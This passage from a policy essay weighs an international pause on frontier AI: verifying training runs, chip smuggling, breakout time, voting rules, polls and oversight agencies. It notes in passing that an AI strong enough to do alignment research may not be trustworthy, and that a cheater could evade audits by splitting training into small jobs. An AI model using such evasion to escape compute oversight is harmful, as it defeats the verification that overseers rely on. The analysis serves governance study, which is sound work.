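In June Anthropic warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Fithian thinks a frontier run is very hard to hide, since it occupies a site bigger than New York's Central Park. Fithian is talking about hiding the site, and Anthropic about hiding what it is used for. Satellite images can reveal a data centre and a power company can measure its electricity use, but neither shows whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

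| Fairly easy to see | Hard to see |
|---|---|
| Chip factories and their suppliers | A few thousand chips in an ordinary building |
| Data centres with 100,000 chips | What a given chip is computing |
| Very large purchases of electricity | Small training runs |
| Chips leaving a monitored factory | A new idea for training models more efficiently |

Training is also hard to distinguish from inference. In reinforcement learning, much of the work is running the model on tasks, which looks much like ordinary use. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors start with the jobs using the most computing power and audit whether they are for capabilities research. This would be practical because a few jobs use most of the power, but it would miss anyone who split prohibited work into many small jobs.

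Paper trails are another source of evidence. Fithian says businesses declare expensive equipment to the tax authorities because they lose large deductions if they don't. However, people already breaking the law can falsify documents. American prosecutors allege that a California server business used false paperwork to send more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, according to *5G CATS* (2026). That paper also cites an estimate that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in three months of 2025. At the price Scher and colleagues give, $1 billion would buy about 32,000 H100s, nearly a third of the fleet that Fithian thinks trained Astra. In each case, investigators worked out the route months or years later.

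These cases show that smugglers can evade export rules, but those rules govern the sale and don't require anyone to check where a chip ends up. A treaty that required countries to track every chip from the factory should prevent more smuggling. Those countries would still have to find the chips smuggled before the treaty took effect.

### How much warning would cheating give?

It is enough for inspectors to catch cheating in time, even if they can't prevent it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used the idea of *breakout time*, the time a country would need to make enough material for a bomb if it broke the rules. Negotiators aimed for about a year, so that others could respond. *AI breakout time*, a forum post, applies this idea to AI and argues for pausing at a lower level of capability. Each model helps researchers build the next one faster, so the closer the best models are to being dangerous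 when the pause begins, the sooner a cheat could build a dangerous one.

*Agreements Have a Clock* finds that breakout time also shrinks as chips improve, so a secret project would reach the frozen frontier sooner even if both sides had otherwise kept the agreement. If a project needed 12 months with today's hardware, it would need about six with twice the computing power. An agreement that gave enough warning in its first year could therefore give too little by its fourth.

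The draft treaty leaves existing chips in place and lets factories make more, so Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that broke the treaty might move quickly. They estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more if every country scrapped its chips and factories, but they rejected this option because it would also end the safe use of AI. The hardwired pause is a compromise between the two, and probably the better design if engineers can make the chips it requires and inspectors can prevent their use for training.

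### Where governments stand

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to slow down AI development. In September President Trump dismissed the risks and said that the United States must keep upgrading its AI to stay ahead of China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). He added that American law already punishes companies for damage their products cause, but such penalties would be of little use against human extinction.

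Trump said in the spring that he had discussed AI safety with Chinese leaders in Beijing, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*. After he met President Xi Jinping again in September, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". A dialogue doesn't commit either side to stop anything, but the draft treaty's first stage is also about transparency and building confidence, so the incident channel could be a small start.

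Two days before that announcement, Altman and Amodei told the UN Security Council that AI could endanger everyone, the Associated Press reported. The council could in principle make a moratorium binding on all UN members, but either the United States or China could veto it. The UN's main contribution so far is technical. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by the UN's scientific advisers, describes a trusted verification system as potentially one of the most important ways to reduce the risk.

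Other countries have some power too. The Netherlands could refuse to let ASML sell its machines, and Germany could withhold Zeiss's mirrors. Fithian thinks this would slow down a superpower that was determined to continue but probably couldn't stop it. Middle powers could also admit AI products only from developers that accepted a pause. The European Commission can already order a dangerous model off the market. Restricting market access might sway a company that needs European customers, but it would have no effect on a military project. It would be much more effective if many countries did it together, since one country acting alone would mostly deprive its own people of AI.

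Members of Congress have more ambitious plans than the president. Besides his bill with Casar, Sanders has one with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would outlaw new AI computing capacity in the United States, according to Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would mostly turn state disclosure rules into federal law, but it would also create an emergency power to shut systems down, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*.

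Krueger reads the November elections as a mandate for a pause, partly because 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres went against the industry. The measures are weak evidence of opposition to AI itself, because people have other reasons to oppose data centres, such as electricity bills. Krueger also cites more relevant polls, in which Americans favour pausing AI development. But he wants an international moratorium, and neither polls nor local votes can bind China.

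A law that stopped only American companies could make the world less safe. In one version of the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, limits that reduce the leading country's chance of causing a catastrophe raise the global risk, because the trailing country keeps racing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* nonetheless includes a domestic pause, during which companies might have to use all their computing power to serve customers. The pause would last only until the government could write rules that let training resume.

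### Would it hold?

Free Beacon doubts that any treaty could hold, given the record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Five recognised states had nuclear weapons when countries ratified it, and four more have acquired them since. On this view, most American allies went without the bomb because the United States promised to defend them, and the treaty didn't deter North Korea or Pakistan.

The same record can look like a success, because President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 or more countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and only nine have them today. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday think this history shows that an agreement on AI is worth trying. Free Beacon is probably right that protection did more than the treaty's text, but an AI agreement could offer protection too, and Scher and colleagues list it among the benefits of joining. A harder problem is that the world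 might not survive even one secret superintelligence, though it has survived four new nuclear powers.

Another objection is that the tools for a moratorium aren't ready. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter written by employees in July, said that the world lacks the technical means to slow the frontier deliberately, according to Fortune (2026). Fithian agrees that the verification tools will take time, but he thinks frontier projects are so large that verification can tolerate a lot of error. His answer works for the next few years, and it gives governments a reason to develop the tools before deciding whether to use them. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend funding verification research now, even though they aren't sure that slowing down would do more good than harm.

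The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert objects in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. This is a serious problem for a rule that stops development at a given level of ability, such as that of top human experts. The draft treaty avoids it by counting computing operations, which inspectors can estimate from the number of chips and how long they ran. But the number of operations is only a proxy for danger, and it tracks danger less well whenever someone finds a better way to train models.

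When Sanders demanded that companies stop at once, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied "Pause to do what?" and argued that halting now could increase the risk of an AI takeover, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). Scher and colleagues would use the time to work on alignment, unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. They argue against relying on a short pause in which AI does the alignment research, because an AI too weak to be dangerous may not be able to solve the problem, and one strong enough to solve it may not be trustworthy.

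Patel's question is also relevant to when a pause should start. Scher and colleagues prefer to pause early because nobody can reliably predict when an AI model will become dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) supports them with a model of a single lab whose existing system poses some risk every month during a pause. In this model, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the accumulated risk while the lab waits, but reduces the risk accumulated afterwards by 0.201. The later risk falls because computing power grows, so the lab spends less time at the later, riskier levels.

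The longer the lab delays the pause, the more dangerous the system it has to hold. In this scenario, a year's pause reduces the total risk only if it begins within about 13 months of the start. That cutoff depends on the model's assumptions, especially that moving twice as fast is at most twice as dangerous. If rushing is more dangerous than that, the sprint after an early pause could also add risk.

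## Who should take part in the decision, and by what rule?

Somebody has to decide when a moratorium ends. The draft treaty would give most of that power to the United States and China, which govern about a fifth of the people who would bear the risk. A better arrangement would have to specify who votes, and how sure or united the voters must be before the moratorium can end.

### Developers, experts, states or everyone

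The smallest possible electorate is the group of companies or states that could build the system. Bostrom and colleagues say its members are often easy to identify, but they object that it leaves out people who could have joined and decided against it. Suppose ten teams have the talent to build a dangerous system. Six conclude that nobody should and turn to other work, while the other four set up laboratories. If only those four vote, the project wins unanimously, though it would have lost 6–4 before the six left. Kate Adamala, who gave up trying to make a mirror cell after studying the danger, would have no say in a vote limited to laboratories still trying.

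People who work in AI seem keener than others on developing it. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of American adults, 52% of AI workers supported unrestricted development, compared with 39% of technology workers in general. At least as many AI workers supported slow, heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both.

Bostrom and colleagues also see a case for shrinking the group. If one of five capable countries would go ahead even after losing the vote, the other four might refuse to let it take part, because only they would be giving up their freedom to act. That seems fair, and the threat of exclusion might persuade the fifth country to accept the result. But excluding a country that would ignore the vote anyway does not make it less dangerous.

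A vote of experts would draw on more knowledge of how a system might fail, but AI researchers have no special knowledge of how much danger a person should accept in return for a cure.

States can make binding laws, which neither developers nor experts can. According to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared in September 2026 that people must keep control of AI. The next day President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. A vote of states would represent people very unequally. In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu's 10,000 or so people have the same vote as India's 1.4 billion. Roussel and colleagues point out that a ruling party is also trying to win the next election, so it may choose a policy that harms the country later.

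The *all-affected principle* holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which only three actors could launch a project, and two of them favour it. The project would affect millions of other people, almost all of whom think it would do harm, so it seems wrong to count only the three actors' votes.

Critics usually object that the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is unworkable, because nobody knows whom a decision will affect until it has been made. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that taking the principle seriously would mean giving nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. Such a wide vote is awkward for a local tax, but it is right for a risk of extinction, because that risk threatens everyone.

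A global referendum would be impractical because no institution could organise it and many governments don't hold free elections even at home. The European Union accounts for its members' unequal populations by passing most of its laws with a double majority, which requires the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the population. On a world scale, this rule would stop small states from outvoting large ones, though China and India, with about 35% of the world's people, would nearly have a joint veto. Governments would still cast the votes, so dictators would vote on behalf of people who didn't freely elect them.

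Future people are even harder to include. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can advise and criticise public bodies but can't block their decisions. Hungary created an ombudsman for future generations in 2008, but a later parliament merged the post into another office. Living voters can always overrule such officials, who can't ask future people what they want. Even if they could ask, the answers would mislead, because anyone alive to give them would live in a world where humanity had survived. It is more practical to count future people's lives among the possible losses.

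### How safe is safe enough?

Suppose that going ahead brings a gain *G* if the system is safe and a loss *L* if it isn't, both compared with holding back. If the probability of safety is *p*, the expected gain is *pG* and the expected loss is *(1 − p)L*. The gain is larger only if

*p > L/(L + G)*

If the loss is 19 times the gain, the system must be more than 95% likely to be safe.

| Loss compared with gain | Probability of safety required | Highest acceptable risk |
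|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| 3 times | 75% | 25% |
| 19 times | 95% | 5% |
| 49 times | 98% | 2% |
| 999 times | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Under the formula, Aaronson's limit of 2%, which he calls his Faust parameter, implies that extinction is 49 times as bad as success is good. Anyone willing to go ahead at a risk of 25%, Amodei's estimate in 2025, must think the gain is at least a third as large as the loss.

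The formula can favour a risky launch. On Bostrom's figures, a 3% probability of safety is enough if the only alternative is never to launch. But if waiting five years would make the launch completely safe, about 4% of people would die during the wait at the actual death rate, and the rest would still get the full benefit. Launching now would then require a probability of safety of about 97%. Much of the disagreement over the threshold is about what would happen if nobody launched yet.

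The formula also leaves open whose numbers to use. The probability of safety is a question of fact, and researchers know more about it than the public does, though nobody knows much. The ratio of loss to gain is a value judgement, and counting future people usually raises it. It would be sensible for citizens or their representatives to set the ratio while experts debate the probability.

### Weitzman's voting rule

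*A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015), by the economist Martin Weitzman, proposes a voting rule with the same arithmetic. It concerns cooling the planet with reflective particles, which might be so cheap that one country could do it alone. The country that wanted the most cooling would then set the temperature for everyone. Weitzman called this country the *free driver*, by analogy with the free rider, who leaves others to pay.

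In his model, each country has a preferred amount of cooling and suffers in proportion to how far the actual amount is from it. Call the cost of each unit of excess *a* and of each unit of shortfall *b*. If countries vote on raising the level one step at a time, total harm is lowest when each step requires a majority of

*a/(a + b)*

Suppose ten countries want 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0 degrees of cooling, and too much cooling does three times as much harm as too little. Under Weitzman's rule, each increase of 0.1 degrees then needs 75% of the vote. Eight countries support going from 0.2 to 0.3 degrees, so that increase passes. Only seven support going to 0.4, so the cooling stops at 0.3. A simple majority would have taken it to 0.5, and a free driver to 1.0. If each 0.1 degrees of shortfall does a country one unit of harm, the total harm is 37 units under Weitzman's rule, 45 under a simple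 majority and 135 under the free driver.

If excess were 19 times as bad as shortfall, each step would need 95% of the vote. This doesn't straightforwardly imply that building a superintelligence should also need 95%.

The countries in Weitzman's model disagree because they want different things, and each is right about its own interests. A cold country, for example, may be better off with less cooling than a hot one. Their votes therefore measure how many countries would gain and how many would lose. Everyone would lose from extinction, so much of the disagreement over dangerous AI is about whether it would cause extinction, and the votes are evidence on that question.

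Suppose 100 judges each have a 60% chance of being right about whether a system is safe, and safe and unsafe systems are equally common. If they judge independently, a vote of 54 to 46 for "safe" makes it 96% likely that the system is safe. If they all copy their answer from the same report, even a unanimous vote makes it only 60% likely. A 95% majority is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for 95% confidence.

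The voters would also have to agree first on how many times worse extinction is than delay. Someone who put the figure at a million would in effect demand unanimity, which gives every voter a veto. And nobody could reverse an extinction, whereas a country can stop spraying particles if the results are bad.

The rule works better for deciding how far to go. Members of a treaty could vote each year on whether to raise the ceiling on training runs, and each increase would need a large majority. Their interests would differ, as in Weitzman's model, and no state could gain by exaggerating its preference, because every vote would count the same. But voting this way is safe only while each step is small enough for people to survive a mistake.

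### What the public says

Nobody has held a vote on superintelligence, so the best evidence of public opinion comes from polls, most of them American. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports the most cited figure, which is that 64% of adults surveyed thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents had first read a description of superhuman AI that mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks".

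The 64% combines the 30% who said "never" with the roughly 34% who wanted to wait for proof of safety. By coincidence, 64% also supported an immediate pause on advanced AI in a separate question. Roussel and colleagues cite the combined figure as the share who want to wait for proof, and say that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates it. But that 2023 poll covered a different question, and found that 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity.

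Several other polls asked about stopping, including one from the summer of 2025 covered in Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. In September 2026 Data for Progress asked about the Sanders and Casar bill, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that Bryson Gillette polled voters again that month. The most revealing poll is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), because it tested the same ban against two different alternatives.

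| Poll | Sample | What people were asked about | For stopping | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 adults | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform people at most tasks, until regulations are stronger | 67% | 16% |
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | No superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever | 64% | 16% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | A ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
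| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same voters | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | A pause on advanced AI until a regulator sets rules, and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% |
| Bryson Gillette, in Mousicos, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything | 58% | Not reported |

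Support for the ban differed by 42 points depending on the alternative offered. In the same AI Policy Institute survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. This proposal is similar to the ban, which only 21% preferred to mandatory standards, although the ban would have applied to anything more powerful than today's systems. People also tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, so the 82% probably overstates support.

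Polls about speed give more consistent results. In February 2026, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In late September, 64% of 2,140 adults thought so (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want AI to advance more slowly, not to stop.

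The most reliable finding is that few Americans want developers left alone. Only 8% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents preferred no regulation to mandatory standards, and only 5% of Bryson Gillette's wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible. Some of these polls come from organisations that campaign for regulation, but the large majorities in the Pew and AP-NORC polls make it unlikely that those organisations invented the concern.

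A poll can be evidence against a developer's claim that the public accepts the risk, but it can't count as consent. Respondents think about the question for a few minutes and don't expect their answers to bind them, and nobody has authorised 2,000 Americans to accept a risk for everyone else. Ignorance doesn't seem to explain opposition to superhuman AI. Among the people who knew most about what AI can already do, 72% wanted superhuman AI delayed or prohibited, compared with 49% of those who knew least.

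### Citizens' assemblies

In a *citizens' assembly*, organisers choose ordinary people by lottery and give them evidence, access to experts and time to argue before they make recommendations. This provides the deliberation that polls lack, but the assemblies on AI so far have mostly discussed how to govern it, not whether anyone should build superintelligence.

In 2023, 11 members of the British public formed a People's Panel that followed the discussions around the government's AI Safety Summit. They called for a global body to govern AI, with citizens taking part. In 2024, Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen residents to discuss European AI policy. The residents welcomed many uses of AI but wanted firm rules and human oversight.

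Neither group could speak for the world, though a worldwide assembly is possible. In 2021 a Global Assembly on the climate brought together 100 people chosen by lottery from many countries. A group that small can't reliably settle a close question, because if exactly half of humanity supported a proposal, chance could easily produce an assembly in which 55% or 45% did.

An assembly also needs someone to put its conclusions into effect. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended liberalising abortion law, but Ireland changed its constitution only after 66% of voters approved in a referendum the next year. An assembly on AI could similarly propose the ratio of loss to gain and explain its reasons, and a legislature or electorate could then vote on the proposal.

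### Handing the decision to an agency

No electorate could vote on every training run, so any workable rule would leave most decisions to an agency. Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to require companies to get one licence before developing a system and another before releasing it. Americans seem open to this. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 65% preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models, while 22% preferred voluntary review. But Labow reports that 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI well.

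An agency's authority has to come from people who can take it back. An elected legislature can create the agency, limit its powers and settle the main value judgement in advance, for example by requiring 99% confidence that people can keep control of a system. The agency would then judge whether a developer had met that standard. If the law said only that AI must be "safe", unelected officials would be deciding how heavily to weigh the possible loss against the possible gain.

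The agency also shouldn't have a stake in the decision. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in the 1970s, partly because the two roles conflicted. An AI agency ordered to help its country beat China would have the same problem.

Even impartial officials have lopsided incentives. The public blames a drug regulator who approves a lethal drug but hardly notices the patients who die waiting for a good one, so regulators have a reason to be too cautious. Fear of blame would give AI regulators the same reason to worry about small accidents, but it wouldn't make them more cautious about extinction, because nobody would be left to blame them.

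Courts can check whether an agency followed the law and gave reasons, but judges are poorly placed to tell whether its estimate of the risk was right. A second team of experts could check the estimate before the agency issued a licence, and the agency could publish its reasons along with any dissent. The legislature would need the power to dismiss the agency's leaders, but not the power to overrule a refusal just because a company complained.

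An international agency would be harder to keep in check. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency report to a board of 35 countries, which can refer a violation to the UN Security Council. Any of the council's five permanent members can then veto a response, so the most powerful countries are the hardest to hold to account. Voters would also have less control, since they would elect a government, which would appoint a delegate to help supervise the agency. A right to leave the treaty would restore some of that control, but it would also let a country leave as soon as it thought it could win the race.

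### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Bostrom argues for much stronger international powers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one mainly through luck. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but physics might have allowed anyone to make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

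The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. In the default condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone opposes, and they can't reliably make one another cooperate. People's motives also vary so much that somebody would use a destructive technology.

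Bostrom doesn't claim to have proved the hypothesis. The remedy depends on who could use the invention to cause a disaster. If any individual could, governments would need extraordinarily effective policing. He describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a device that continuously records what they do. If only a few powerful states could, they would need a way to bind one another but wouldn't have to watch everybody. Frontier AI is closer to the second case for now, because a large training run needs a huge data centre. It would move towards the first if people learned to train dangerous systems on home computers.

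The main objection is that a body powerful enough to protect everyone could also oppress them, a danger Bostrom acknowledges. If that oppression never ended, it would itself be an existential catastrophe. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that totalitarian rule would last longest under a world government, because no free country would remain to set an example or take in refugees.

The two dangers can therefore go into the same calculation. If permanent tyranny is half as bad as extinction, an agency that lowers the risk of extinction by five percentage points is worth having unless it raises the risk of permanent tyranny by more than ten points. Nobody can measure either probability, but governments can reduce the risk of tyranny by limiting what the agency may do. An inspectorate that counts chips and can halt training runs, but has no army and doesn't monitor private citizens, is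 far less threatening than Bostrom's extreme version.

Those limits would matter most if an international body built a superintelligence itself, as the draft treaty would eventually allow. Whoever controlled that system might be able to ignore courts, voters and member states, so other people would need the power to stop the project before training began.
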